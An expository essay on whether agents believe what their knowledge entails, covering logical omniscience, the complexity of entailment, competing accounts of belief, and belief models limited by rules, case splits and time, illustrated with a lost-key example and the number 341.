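# Whether an agent believes what its knowledge entails when its inference is limited or random

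## What a knowledge base entails and what an agent derives from it

An agent can have enough information to answer a question and still not have the answer. A person who can multiply and divide, and who hears that a house number is 341, can establish that the number is not prime because it is 11 times 31. Most people would have to work this out, and some would give up or make a mistake. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists therefore distinguish what a body of information entails from what an agent derives from it. What the information entails depends only on the information, while what the agent derives also depends on its rules of reasoning, how long it has and, in some cases, chance. The difficult question is whether the agent believes a conclusion that its information entails but that it has not yet derived.

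The difference between what a knowledge base entails and what an agent derives from it is easy to overlook. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) quotes Alan Turing, who thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Turing called this assumption very useful but false.

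### Entailment

A knowledge base is the set of sentences an agent starts with, which need not be true. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in teaching slides on storing information so that a program can reason from it, include any assumed connections between words in this set. "Fido is a dog" does not by itself entail "Fido is a mammal", because logic leaves open what "dog" and "mammal" stand for. If the knowledge base also contains "every dog is a mammal", the entailment holds.

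A knowledge base KB entails a sentence α, written KB ⊨ α, if α is true in every possible situation where all of KB is true. Logicians call such a situation a model of KB.

Take a base of three sentences about a lost key, and call it KEY. The key is in the drawer (p) or in the coat (q). If it is in the drewer, it is in the house (r). If it is in the coat, it is in the house. In symbols these are p ∨ q, p → r and q → r, where an "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. Three letters, each true or false, give eight situations:

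| p | q | r | p ∨ q | p → r | q → r | Whole base true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T | T | yes |
| T | T | F | T | F | F | no |
| T | F | T | T | T | T | yes |
| T | F | F | T | F | T | no |
| F | T | T | T | T | T | yes |
| F | T | F | T | T | F | no |
| F | F | T | F | T | T | no |
| F | F | F | F | T | T | no |

Three of the eight rows satisfy the base, and r is true in all three, so KEY ⊨ r. The base entails neither p nor q, because each is false in one of the three rows. An agent with this information is entitled to conclude that the key is in the house, but it cannot tell where.

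The house number gives a second knowledge base, NUMBER, which contains the sentence n = 341 and the rules of arithmetic. It entails that n is composite, meaning that n is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. Nobody could list all the situations in a table, because there are infinitely many. The entailment holds because 11 × 31 = 341 in every situation that obeys the rules.

### Derivation

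A derivation is a finite sequence of rule applications or computing steps that leads from the knowledge base to a conclusion. The usual symbol is ⊢. In course slides on logical agents, Weld and Fox write KB ⊢ᵢ α when the inference procedure i derives α from KB. The subscript matters because two agents with the same knowledge base but different procedures can reach different conclusions.

We can derive r from KEY by cases. If p is true, r follows by the second sentence, and if q is true, r follows by the third. By the first sentence, p or q is true, so r is true. Brachman and Levesque have a puzzle with the same form. Three blocks stand in a stack, and the top one is green and the bottom one is not. Is there a green block directly on top of one that is not green? Yes, and we don't need to know the colour of the middle block to show it. If the middle block is green, it sits on the bottom one,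 which is not green. If the middle block is not green, the green top block sits on it.

For NUMBER, the schoolbook method is to try the primes in order. Dividing 341 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders of 1, 2, 1 and 5. Dividing it by 11 gives exactly 31, so the agent reaches its conclusion after five divisions.

A procedure is sound if it derives only what the base entails: whenever KB ⊢ᵢ α, also KB ⊨ α. It is complete if it can derive everything the base entails: whenever KB ⊨ α, also KB ⊢ᵢ α. A procedure can have either property without the other. Suppose an agent's only rule is modus ponens, the step from "if A then B" and A to B. The rule is sound, but it never applies to KEY, because neither p nor q is in the base as a separate sentence. The agent therefore cannot derive r, although KEY entails it. A procedure that accepts every sentence is complete but useless, because it also accepts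 sentences the base does not entail. Soundness also requires more than a true conclusion. If an agent concludes p because people mostly leave keys in drawers, the key may well be there, but the inference is unsound because KEY does not entail p.

### Belief as truth in every open world

The standard formal account of belief defines it in terms of possible worlds, without reference to derivation. It comes from Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) sets out the modern version. A possible world is a complete way things might be. For an agent in a given world, the open worlds are those compatible with everything the agent believes. The agent believes α if and only if α is true in every open world.

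If an agent's only information is KEY, its open worlds correspond to the three rows marked "yes". Since r is true in all of them, the agent believes r without having taken a step of reasoning. More generally, if an agent believes every sentence in a set Γ, and Γ ⊨ α, then it also believes α.

1. By the definition of belief, every open world makes all of Γ true.
2. By the definition of entailment, each of those worlds makes α true as well, so the agent believes α.

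Belief is therefore closed under entailment, meaning that the agent believes everything its beliefs together entail. If Γ is empty, the same two lines show that the agent believes every logical truth. The proof does not depend on which worlds are open, so changing the model to make the agent more or less introspective or reliable does not affect closure.

Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it knows everything its knowledge entails. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven closure conditions that go by the name, including knowing all valid sentences and knowing whatever follows by an implication one also knows. Closure under entailment is the strongest and implies the other six. It means that anyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win, and anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows Fermat's Last Theorem.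 It also leaves reasoning without a purpose. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, cite Robert Stalnaker's remark that computation makes no sense as an activity of an agent who already knows every consequence of its knowledge.

In 1962, before the problem had a name, Hintikka warned that one cannot infer "he knows that q" from "he knows that p" just because q follows from p, since the person may not see that it follows. His first response was to keep the logic but reinterpret it. If an argument someone would accept could show him that q follows from what he knows, Hintikka called it "indefensible" for him to keep denying that he knows q. Jago argues that this defence fails because some sentences are too long for any physical agent to parse and some people reject the rules of classical logic, so some entailments cannot be shown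 by any argument the agent would accept. If the defence requires only that a proof exist, whether or not the agent would accept it, then "indefensible" means only that q follows, which is no reason to credit anyone with knowing q. Jago's objection looks decisive against the defence as an account of what people actually believe. It does less damage to a more modest reading, on which the possible-worlds definition describes implicit belief (whatever the agent's information entails) and leaves explicit belief (what the agent actually holds) to another theory.

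Hintikka changed his mind. In "Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated", a 1975 paper that he later reprinted in a collection, Hintikka (1989) called the assumption of logical omniscience obviously mistaken. He blamed a tacit premise of the two-line proof, that every world open to the agent is logically possible. A person who has not worked out all the consequences of what they know may have to leave open options that contain a hidden contradiction.

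### Why no procedure can match logical omniscience

Every knowledge base has infinitely many consequences. KEY entails r, for example, so it also entails "r or s" for every sentence s. No finite agent could list them all, which is an obstacle to treating logical omniscience as an idealisation that a good enough reasoner would approach. A fairer demand is that the agent correctly answer whether its base entails any given sentence. The results on this demand come from the theory of computation.

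For sentences like those in KEY, built from letters with "and", "or", "not" and "if", the truth table always gives the answer, but a table for m letters has 2ᵐ rows. That is 8 rows for KEY, about a thousand for ten letters, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300 letters. Computer scientists count a method as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for entailment, and there is good reason to think that none exists.

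The reason is that propositional entailment is coNP-complete. *Complexity Theory* (Dawar, 2007) explains the "coNP" part using the closely related problem of whether a formula is true on every row of its truth table. A single row that makes the formula false refutes it, and anyone who has the row can check it quickly. A formula that is true on every row has no comparable evidence that is short in every case. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence, and NP is the corresponding class for "yes" answers. "Complete" means that every problem in coNP translates efficiently into a question about entailment. A polynomial-time method for entailment would therefore solve all of them efficiently and prove that P = NP, so any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. Almost all complexity theorists believe that P and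 NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so nobody has ruled out such a method.

It is also a barrier only to handling every case. Many particular cases are easy, and which ones are easy depends on the procedure. Aaronson's example is the pigeonhole principle, that 1,001 pigeons cannot occupy 1,000 holes with at most one to a hole. A person sees this at once, but when it is written as a propositional formula, large classes of algorithms provably need exponentially many steps because they try one arrangement of pigeons after another.

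Sentences with "every" and "some", such as the rules of arithmetic in NUMBER, belong to first-order logic, where the barrier is unconditional. First-order entailment is undecidable, meaning that no procedure, however much time it has, halts with the correct answer on every question. Alonzo Church and Turing proved this in the 1930s, ending David Hilbert's hope of a mechanical test for validity. Undecidability is compatible with completeness. Kurt Gödel had already given a complete set of axioms for first-order logic in his dissertation of 1930, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* recounts. If the base entails α, an agent that runs through all possible derivations in order of length will eventually find a derivation of α. If the base does not entail α, the search may go on forever, and the agent has no general way to tell whether a derivation is still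 to come.

Limiting the length of the derivation makes the question decidable again, but not practical to answer. Gödel raised this version in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. A computer could determine whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols by checking every candidate. But even with only two symbols to choose from, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and Aaronson notes that the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished.

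NUMBER is too small to be hard, but with longer numbers some tasks become much harder than others. Multiplying two d-digit numbers by the school method takes about d² steps. The fastest known method for the reverse task of finding the prime factors of a d-digit number takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of d steps. Testing whether a number is composite is much easier, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* reports that a polynomial-time test has existed since 2004. So an agent can often establish that a 400-digit number has factors but have no practical way to find them, even though its knowledge base entails both that they exist and what they are. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on this. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, point out that reasoning about an eavesdropper who cannot factor large numbers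 requires a model in which the eavesdropper is not logically omniscient.

### Stopping too early and answering at random

An agent can fail to believe something its knowledge base entails for reasons that have little to do with inference. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts a case of Stalnaker's in which William III of England knows that his country can avoid a war with France. It follows that England can avoid a nuclear war with France, but William has no concept of a nuclear weapon and would not have acquired one by thinking longer.

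An agent that grasps the conclusion can still fail to infer it by stopping too early. It may run out of time, as when someone tries 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors of 341 and then has to leave, or it may run out of applicable rules, like the agent with only modus ponens. Halpern and Pucella model such an agent as an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?". The algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only when the sentence is true in every open world and "No" only when the sentence is false in at least one. Soundness puts no condition on "?", so an agent that stops early can be sound and simply believe less than its base entails. If its procedure is deterministic, it will stop at the same place every time.

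Inference can also be stochastic, meaning that the procedure makes random choices and may answer the same question differently on different runs. Whether KB ⊢ᵢ α holds has a yes-or-no answer when the procedure is deterministic, but a stochastic procedure has only a probability of deriving α on a given run. Suppose an agent must decide whether 341 is prime and has time for one division. If 341 is composite, it has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is a little over 18, so the agent picks a divisor at random from 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. Only 11 divides 341. If the agent answers "composite" when the division is exact and "don't know" otherwise, it is never wrong, but it reaches the conclusion on only about one run in seven. If it instead answers "prime" whenever there is a remainder, it is wrong on about six runs in seven.

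## What it takes to believe a consequence

An agent whose only rule is modus ponens can hold all three sentences of KEY without ever deriving r. Whether it believes that the key is in the house depends on what belief is, and philosophers and computer scientists have four main accounts. On the storage account, an agent believes only the sentences written in its knowledge base. On the implicit-belief account, it believes whatever the base entails. On the access account, it believes what it would produce if asked, within some limit of effort. On the interpretation account, it believes whatever best explains its choices, given what it wants.

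| Account | KEY: does the agent believe r? | NUMBER: does it believe that n is composite? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | No, because r is not one of the three sentences | No |
| Implicit belief | Yes | Yes, and also that the factors are 11 and 31 |
| Access | Yes, if the limit allows a proof by cases | Yes, if the limit allows five divisions |
| Interpretation | Yes, if it searches the house and not the car | Yes, if it acts accordingly, say by setting out n chairs in 11 equal rows |

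### Storage and entailment

The storage account is the easiest to make precise. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, gives each agent a set of sentences, and the agent explicitly believes exactly those sentences. The agent's open worlds are those where every sentence in the set is true, and it implicitly believes whatever is true in all of them. Lorini therefore defines the open worlds from the stored sentences, whereas Hintikka took them as given.

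An agent believes more than it has explicitly stored. Almost everyone believes that 7 is less than 1,000,004, though hardly anyone has ever had the thought. *Belief and Bounded Rationality* (Jago 2006) gives the example of believing that there are no dancing elephants in the room. If belief were only storage, an agent that stored "the key is in the drawer or in the coat" would not believe "the key is in the coat or in the drawer". Someone offered either $7 or $1,000,004 takes the larger sum without working anything out, and the natural explanation is that they already believed it was larger. This counts against the reply that people don't yet believe such things and are only disposed to believe them once the subject comes up.

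Implicit belief has the opposite fault, because it makes every agent logically omniscient. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, finds the idea that people already believe what their beliefs entail in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates asks a slave boy for the side of a square with twice the area of a square of side 2. The boy says 4, which gives an area of 16, and then 3, which gives 9. Socrates suggests the diagonal of the original square, the boy agrees, and Socrates concludes that the boy had the true notion in him all along. Parikh points out that if the boy already had the belief, he did not need the deduction, yet Socrates had to lead him through it. The boy had also confidently asserted something incompatible with the right answer, which is hard to explain if he believed that answer from the start.

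### Levesque's two kinds of belief

In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque published "A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief", in which Bα means "the agent explicitly believes α" and Lα means "the agent implicitly believes α". He wanted explicit beliefs not to be closed under entailment, but to be more than a list of sentences. He therefore replaced possible worlds with situations. In a possible world every propositional letter is either true or false, but in a situation a letter may also be both or neither.

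The connectives work much as usual. "Not A" is true where A is false, and false where A is true. "A or B" is true where at least one of the two is true, and "if A then B" is short for "not A, or B". The two operators then differ in what they range over:

- Bα holds if α is true in every situation the agent leaves open. A sentence that is both true and false counts as true here.
- Lα holds if α is true in every possible world that agrees with one of those situations on everything the situation settles.

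Suppose an agent explicitly believes the three sentences of KEY and has no other information. The agent's beliefs allow a situation in which p is both true and false, q is false, and r is neither true nor false. In that situation "p or q" is true because p is true, "if p then r" is true because p is also false, and "if q then r" is true because q is false. But r is not true, so the agent doesn't explicitly believe r. No possible world agrees with this situation, because no world makes p both true and false. The worlds that count for implicit belief are the three rows that satisfy KEY, and r is true in all of them, so the agent implicitly believes r.

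The same situation blocks modus ponens, since it makes "p" and "if p then r" true without making r true. The agent does explicitly believe a weaker conclusion, that either r is true or one of p and q is both true and false. It also believes "coat or drawer" if it believes "drawer or coat", which the storage account does not guarantee. Levesque proved that explicit belief can be computed efficiently in a common case, where the base is a list of clauses, each an "or" of letters and negated letters. An agent with only that base explicitly believes a further clause if and only if the clause contains every part of some clause on the list. KEY consists of "p or q", "not p or r" and "not q or r", so the agent does not explicitly believe r, because r does not contain every part of any of these clauses.

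As a description of people, however, Levesque's logic gets the right result for a doubtful reason. Someone who misses that the key is in the house has usually just not gone through the two cases, rather than left open that the key both is and isn't in the drawer. Going through the cases would give them the belief, but the logic doesn't represent any step of reasoning that turns an implicit belief into an explicit one.

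### Adding awareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern extended Levesque's logic to several agents in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), and offered a rival that uses only ordinary possible worlds. In the rival logic, each agent is aware of a set of sentences, and it explicitly believes a sentence when it implicitly believes it and is aware of it. Liu and Ju, in *Belief, Awareness, and Two-Dimensional Logic*, compare awareness to a sieve that takes in everything the agent's information entails and lets through only the sentences the agent is aware of.

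In one sense, being aware of a sentence means understanding it, so anyone aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, notes that explicit belief is then closed under implication after all. An agent that explicitly believes "if p then r" is aware of r, and since r is true in all the open worlds of KEY, the agent explicitly believes r without having reasoned. This kind of awareness explains why William III had no beliefs about nuclear war. It doesn't explain why someone might not believe a conclusion when they have every concept needed but haven't done the proof.

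Giordani's main objection is that a person can be aware of a theorem and unsure whether it is true. Anyone who wonders whether 341 is composite understands the sentence "341 is composite", so by the definition they already explicitly believe it. Giordani also cites Gottlob Frege, who adopted Law V as an axiom, though it turned out to be contradictory. The usual version of the logic requires an agent's implicit beliefs to be consistent, which implies that Frege never believed Law V.

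Awareness can instead mean being able to work out whether a sentence follows within a given time. That deals with the person wondering about 341, but Jago asks why we shouldn't then define belief by this ability and drop the rest of the apparatus. Halpern and Pucella prove a theorem that supports him. For any finite set of sentences, there is an awareness model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. In their construction the agent has no open worlds, so every sentence is trivially true in all of them, and the awareness set alone determines what the agent knows. Models with impossible worlds, or with an algorithm that answers queries, can reproduce the same finite set. So we can't tell which of these models is right about what belief is by checking whether they can describe an agent's beliefs correctly. Parikh similarly complains that logicians throughout the literature start from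 a logic that yields omniscience and adjust it before they have said how anyone would measure what a person believes.

### What an agent would answer

The access account does let us measure belief, by asking the agent. This gives the right results for 7 and 1,000,004, for the elephants, and for theorems that the agent could not prove. Jago defends a similar principle, that we shouldn't ascribe a belief to agents if their cognitive limits would prevent them from assenting to it.

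It is hard to decide how much effort an agent may need to derive a consequence and still count as believing it. Parikh cites a puzzle that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman discussed in his Nobel lecture. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the correct answer is 5 cents. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students got the question wrong, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan. If believing a consequence means being able to derive it within two seconds, these students did not believe that the ball cost 5 cents, but many of them presumably did if the limit is a minute and they are asked to check.

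Parikh doubts that any objective distance between premises and conclusion could determine which consequences a person believes. If a woman with a bad cough tells her husband that she has a doctor's appointment at 2:30, whether he knows that she can't pick up their daughter at 3 depends on his habits at least as much as on the length of the inference. A chess champion may see 20 moves ahead in an endgame but usually not in the middle of a game. A series of easy steps can also make a hard argument. In a long list of sentences, each may be obviously equivalent to the next while the equivalence of the first and the last is very hard to see. If we say that people believe whatever follows easily from what they believe, applying the rule over and over makes them logically omniscient again.

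The wording of the question matters too. Answering "Is 341 equal to 11 × 31?" takes one multiplication, but answering "Is 341 prime?" takes several divisions. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses an example from the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo in which two people both know how to spell "dreamt". When asked for an English word ending in MT, one thinks of it and the other is stuck, although the second person would immediately say yes if asked whether "dreamt" is such a word. Researchers who test language models for beliefs also have to choose between such wordings.

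The obvious remedy is to ascribe belief relative to a question and an amount of effort, and logicians have built hierarchies of belief this way. The drawback is that the agent no longer has a single set of beliefs, but that seems acceptable. Once we know what the students would say after two seconds and after a minute, it is unclear what else there is to know about their belief.

### Beliefs that explain choices

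The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that only someone trying to predict an agent's behaviour can discern its beliefs. The predictor treats the agent as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett knows that people are not perfectly rational, so the predictor starts by assuming that they are and, in words Jago quotes from him, "revises downwards as circumstances dictate".

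Jago objects that this method assumes the rationality that is in doubt. A chess player knows the rules and can see the board, and together these entail which moves win, if any do. Dennett's predictor should therefore expect the player to find a win whenever there is one, and should expect first-year students to do very well in their logic exams. Dennett says that outright slips, such as a newspaper seller giving the wrong change, are malfunctions, and that we shouldn't look for a rational explanation of them. Jago accepts this for the seller but not for the chess player, who had a good reason for missing the win, such as running out of time or being unable to look far enough ahead.

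Jago can't find a workable method for revising downwards. Discarding the beliefs with the longest justifications first would fail, because a mathematician who has spent months on a theorem holds beliefs in that field with very long justifications, yet misses much shorter inferences elsewhere. Jago therefore builds upwards, starting with the sentences that the agent's observations support. He adds what the agent could infer one step at a time, and stops at the smallest number of steps that explains what the agent does. Someone who reads KEY and goes straight to search the house gets credit for the proof by cases, and for other inferences of that length on the same subject. This is still an interpretation account, so Jago's objection applies to Dennett's starting point and not to reading beliefs off choices.

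Parikh also infers beliefs from choices, and distinguishes two kinds. An agent e-believes a sentence if it is true in every relevant world where the agent's current plan can work. A dog digging for a bone e-believes that there is a bone under it. Within one plan, e-belief is closed under entailment, by the same short proof as in Hintikka's model, and Parikh remarks that creatures without language turn out to have logical omniscience. The dog also e-believes that 341 is 11 times 31, because arithmetic is true wherever its plan works. This is harmless as a description of the plan, but we wouldn't ordinarily say that the dog holds this opinion.

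The other kind, i-belief, is for agents with a language. Suppose an usher plans to set out 341 chairs in equal rows if the number is composite, and otherwise to leave one chair out. To decide, she consults her stored sentences, and if the answer isn't there, she tries to derive it with the time and energy she has. If she gives up after dividing by 7 and sets out 17 rows of 20, she does not i-believe that 341 is composite, although her information entails it. Parikh treats a deduction as a change of belief state without outside input. The change is non-deterministic because an agent in the same state may make different deductions.

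Choices can also reveal beliefs that don't fit together. Parikh's example is Carol, who gives credence 0.3 to X, 0.3 to Y and 0.8 to "X or Y". An opponent who bets $3 on X, $3 on Y and $2 against "X or Y" at her odds wins at least $2 from her whatever happens. Parikh calls such beliefs incoherent rather than inconsistent. They are unwise, and a theory that assumes rational agents can't account for them, but nothing prevents Carol from having them and accepting the bets.

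### Stalnaker on deduction

Robert Stalnaker combines interpretation with possible worlds. He treats a belief state as a disposition to act, which we explain by a set of worlds the agent leaves open. On this view an agent believes everything its beliefs entail, so Stalnaker has to explain what people gain from deduction. *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, divides his answer into two theories. The first is that deduction brings together dispositions that were separate before, and the second is that it yields information about sentences.

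The first theory assumes that minds are fragmented. A person may have several belief states at once, each guiding action in different circumstances. Suppose one state contains "p or q" and "if p then r", and another contains "if q then r". The first state leaves open a world where the key is in the coat and outside the house. The second leaves open a world where the key is in neither the coat nor the house. So neither state amounts to believing r, but a state that combines them does. Stalnaker compares this to a machine that takes two numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together the components determine whether the sum is even, but the machine can't act on that information until someone adds a third component that compares the other two.

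Fragmentation alone can't handle NUMBER, because "341 is 11 times 31" is true in every possible world and so belongs to every fragment. Stalnaker also needs the second theory, on which the person lacks the information that the sentence "341 is composite" expresses a truth. The sentence expresses a falsehood in some worlds, because what it expresses depends on what the numerals mean. The person's knowledge of how numerals and arithmetical rules work would settle whether the sentence is true, but that knowledge is split between separate fragments.

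Critics have mostly attacked the idea that an agent's beliefs are split into fragments. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes Zeynep Soysal's objection that a chess player has the rules and the position in mind together during a game, so it is ad hoc to posit a split whenever someone misses a consequence. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* grants most of Stalnaker's assumptions and argues that fragmentation still fails. One form of the problem needs only three formulas. Suppose an agent sees at once that the first entails the second and that the second entails the third. The belief state guiding the agent then rules out every world where the first is true and the second isn't, and every world where the second is true and the third isn't. It therefore rules out every world where the first is true and the third isn't, so the agent should also be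 able to see that the first entails the third, but real people sometimes can't. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly observes that people can often put two or three facts together but not seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this.

The three-formula argument is hard to answer by adding fragments, because each fragment is closed under entailment by construction. Soysal's *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* keeps Stalnaker's view that mathematical ignorance concerns sentences but replaces the fragments with a computational model of belief. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise explains the failures by how the mind processes its representations. A device that compares two formulas at a time could succeed on the first and second and on the second and third but fail on the first and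 third, even if what it stores is undivided. These replacements bring Stalnaker's view close to the access account, since what the agent believes depends on what its procedure can do with its information.

### Omniscience as a commitment

Perhaps people ought to believe every consequence of their beliefs, even if nobody does. Jago gives a moderate version of this view, in which the sentences an agent has judged true are the least it believes, and the consequences those judgements commit it to are the most it could believe. An agent can be committed to r without having thought of r. But if it denies r and someone shows it the proof by cases, it has to withdraw either the denial or one of the three sentences of KEY. Jago adds that the logic of commitment can't be classical, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything, and a person with two conflicting beliefs isn't committed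 to everything.

Parikh calls an agent incomplete if it fails to endorse a consequence, and incoherent if it denies one. The slave boy was both. The two faults don't deserve the same criticism, and incompleteness often deserves none. Jago compares someone who loses at chess because he thinks the queen moves one square at a time with a novice who misses a win that a strong computer needs hours to find. We can blame the first player but not the novice.

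A stronger view makes omniscience itself the standard of rationality and says that real agents meet it "implicitly". In *Logical Omnipotence and Two notions of Implicit Belief*, Dantas argues that the norm of believing all and only what one's knowledge base entails is either trivial or too demanding, depending on what "believe" means. If it means "implicitly believe", and implicit belief is by definition whatever the base entails, the norm requires only that the base entail what it entails. Every agent with a consistent base complies, including one whose base is empty. If "believe" means "have in store", only a reasoner without cognitive limits could comply, which Dantas calls the problem of logical omnipotence. Such a reasoner is also a poor model for limited agents. With unlimited speed, it could factor any number by guessing at random and checking each guess, but this method would be impractical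 for a person factoring a long number.

Dantas proposes two notions of belief that keep the norm from being either empty or impossible to satisfy. A belief is accessible if the agent's own pattern of inference would produce it from the available information. It is stable if the agent, reasoning indefinitely, would eventually hold it and never again lose it. In classical first-order logic, a finite agent can satisfy the norm under either notion by searching systematically through derivations and storing the finitely many theorems it has found so far. The two notions can differ for agents that retract conclusions. If an agent starts with a sentence, deletes it at the first step and never restores it, the belief is accessible but not stable.

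Dantas's norm improves on one that is impossible to break or impossible to meet, but neither accessible nor stable belief includes a deadline. An agent that tries divisors in order has an accessible and stable belief about the factors of a 400-digit number, even if the search would outlast the universe. The norm requires a sound and complete method, which an agent can have without finding the factors by the time it needs them.

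## Inference limited by rules, depth and time

To describe what an agent believes at a given moment, we have to specify how far its reasoning has got. Logicians have done this by limiting the rules an agent may use, the number of suppositions it may make at once, or the time it may take. None of the models below uses probabilities, and in most of them the same information and the same limit always produce the same beliefs.

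### An incomplete set of rules

In the deduction model, which the computer scientist Kurt Konolige introduced in 1984, an agent has a set of base sentences and a set of inference rules. It believes every sentence that the rules can derive from the base, in any number of steps. The rules must be sound but may be incomplete, so the agent need not believe everything its base entails.

Whether an agent with the base KEY believes r then depends on its rules. Modus ponens alone adds nothing to the three sentences. A rule for joining sentences with "and" would give the agent infinitely many more beliefs, but r would not be among them. With a rule for proof by cases, the agent derives r in one step. With resolution, a rule common in theorem-proving programs, it needs two. Resolution yields "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C", so the agent can first derive "q or r" from "p or q" and "not p or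 r", then derive r from "q or r" and "not q or r".

Levesque objected that the choice of rules is ad hoc, as Klassen (2015) recounts in *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics*. More seriously, restricting the rules does not restrict the length of a derivation. Suppose a base contains p₁ and a million sentences, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on. An agent with only modus ponens believes the last letter in the chain, because its beliefs include whatever the rule yields in any number of steps. Similarly, an agent whose rules are enough for long division already believes what the factors of a 400-digit number are. Duc, in *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, counts the deduction model as a theory of implicit belief, since the agent would still have to infer most of the beliefs it has under the model.

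Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, replace the rules with a machine that must answer every question in finite time. The operation TELL gives the machine a new sentence, and ASK returns "yes" or "no" to a question. The agent believes exactly the sentences to which ASK returns "yes". Kaplan and Schubert intend the machine to cover only what a person infers without conscious effort. Most people who can correctly answer "Is twelve a prime number?" will maintain that they knew the answer all along, but most who can answer "Is 97 a prime number?" will say that they worked it out and now know it. On this account, the second group's beliefs changed when they reflected and then used TELL to give the machine the result. The model works with many different machines, so it leaves open which inferences come without effort.

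### Counting case splits

In 2004 Yongmei Liu, Gerhard Lakemeyer and Levesque proposed a limit that applies equally to every agent. They sorted beliefs into levels numbered by how many suppositions the agent may nest inside one another. Their two-part definition applies to a knowledge base written as a list of clauses.

Unit propagation does not count toward the agent's inference limit. Whenever the list contains a letter or a negated letter standing alone, the agent deletes its opposite from the other clauses, adds the shortened clauses to the list, and repeats this until nothing changes. For example, it gets r from p and "not p or r". At level 0 the agent believes a clause if the resulting list contains that clause or some part of it. Level 0 therefore allows the simple modus ponens that Levesque's 1984 logic blocked. Klassen notes that Levesque came to consider the older logic too weak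 in this respect.

The case split is the part that takes effort. An agent believes a sentence at level 1 if, for some letter, it would believe the sentence at level 0 whether it supposed the letter true or false. Level 2 allows another split inside each of these cases, and so on.

As clauses, KEY consists of "p or q", "not p or r" and "not q or r". No letter stands alone, so unit propagation does nothing and the agent does not believe r at level 0. At level 1 it can split on p:

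- If p is true, propagation deletes "not p" from the second clause, which leaves r.
- If p is false, propagation deletes p from the first clause, which leaves q. It then deletes "not q" from the third clause, which leaves r.

The agent gets r in both cases, so it believes r at level 1. It could also split on r itself. If r is false, propagation yields "not p" and "not q", which together remove both p and q from "p or q". The empty clause that remains is a contradiction, so the agent can rule out this case.

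The levels are sound, and each includes everything in the levels below it. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, also show that an agent believes exactly what its base entails if the number of splits is at least the number of letters. An agent with KEY therefore never needs more than three splits.

At any fixed level, a computer can work out in polynomial time what the agent believes. Chen and colleagues give a bound of 2ᵏ × nᵏ⁺³ steps, up to a constant factor, where k is the level and n is the combined length of the base and the question. For a combined length of 100, each further split multiplies the bound by 200, from a million steps at level 0 to 200 million at level 1 and 40 billion at level 2.

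If the level is part of the input rather than fixed in advance, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It contains both NP and coNP, and most complexity theorists think it is larger than either. So deciding whether an agent believes a sentence at level k can be harder than deciding whether the sentence follows from the agent's knowledge base at all.

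Chen and colleagues explain this surprising result by the need to spend a limited number of splits well. In propositional form, one of their examples has four clauses:

- a or b or h
- a or not b or h
- not a or c or h
- not a or not c or h

Together these entail h, and the agent can show this with two splits. It can split on a, and then on c if a is true or on b if a is false. If it splits on b or c first and on a second, it does not reach h in every case. Chen and colleagues extend this idea to problems that the agent can solve only by splitting in a certain order. The agent chooses each split but has to reach its conclusion however the split turns out, so planning the splits is like planning moves against an opponent.

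Belief levels are useful only if a few splits are usually enough. *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief* (2017) tests whether they are, using Sudoku, Minesweeper and a program called LIMBO that reasons with belief levels. The results suggest that they are, but both puzzles have a few regular rules, and everyday knowledge is much less regular.

Klassen objects that the definition makes an agent's beliefs depend on how a sentence is divided into letters. Suppose an agent believes at level 0 that the weather will be either hot and wet or cold and dry. If "hot", "wet", "cold" and "dry" are separate letters, the agent must also believe one of the two forecasts, because the rules for level 0 allow belief in an "or" of compound sentences only through belief in one of them. If "hot and wet" is a single letter and "cold and dry" is another, the agent can believe the "or" without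 believing either forecast. Klassen avoids this problem by representing the agent's information as sets of partial descriptions of the world instead of clauses.

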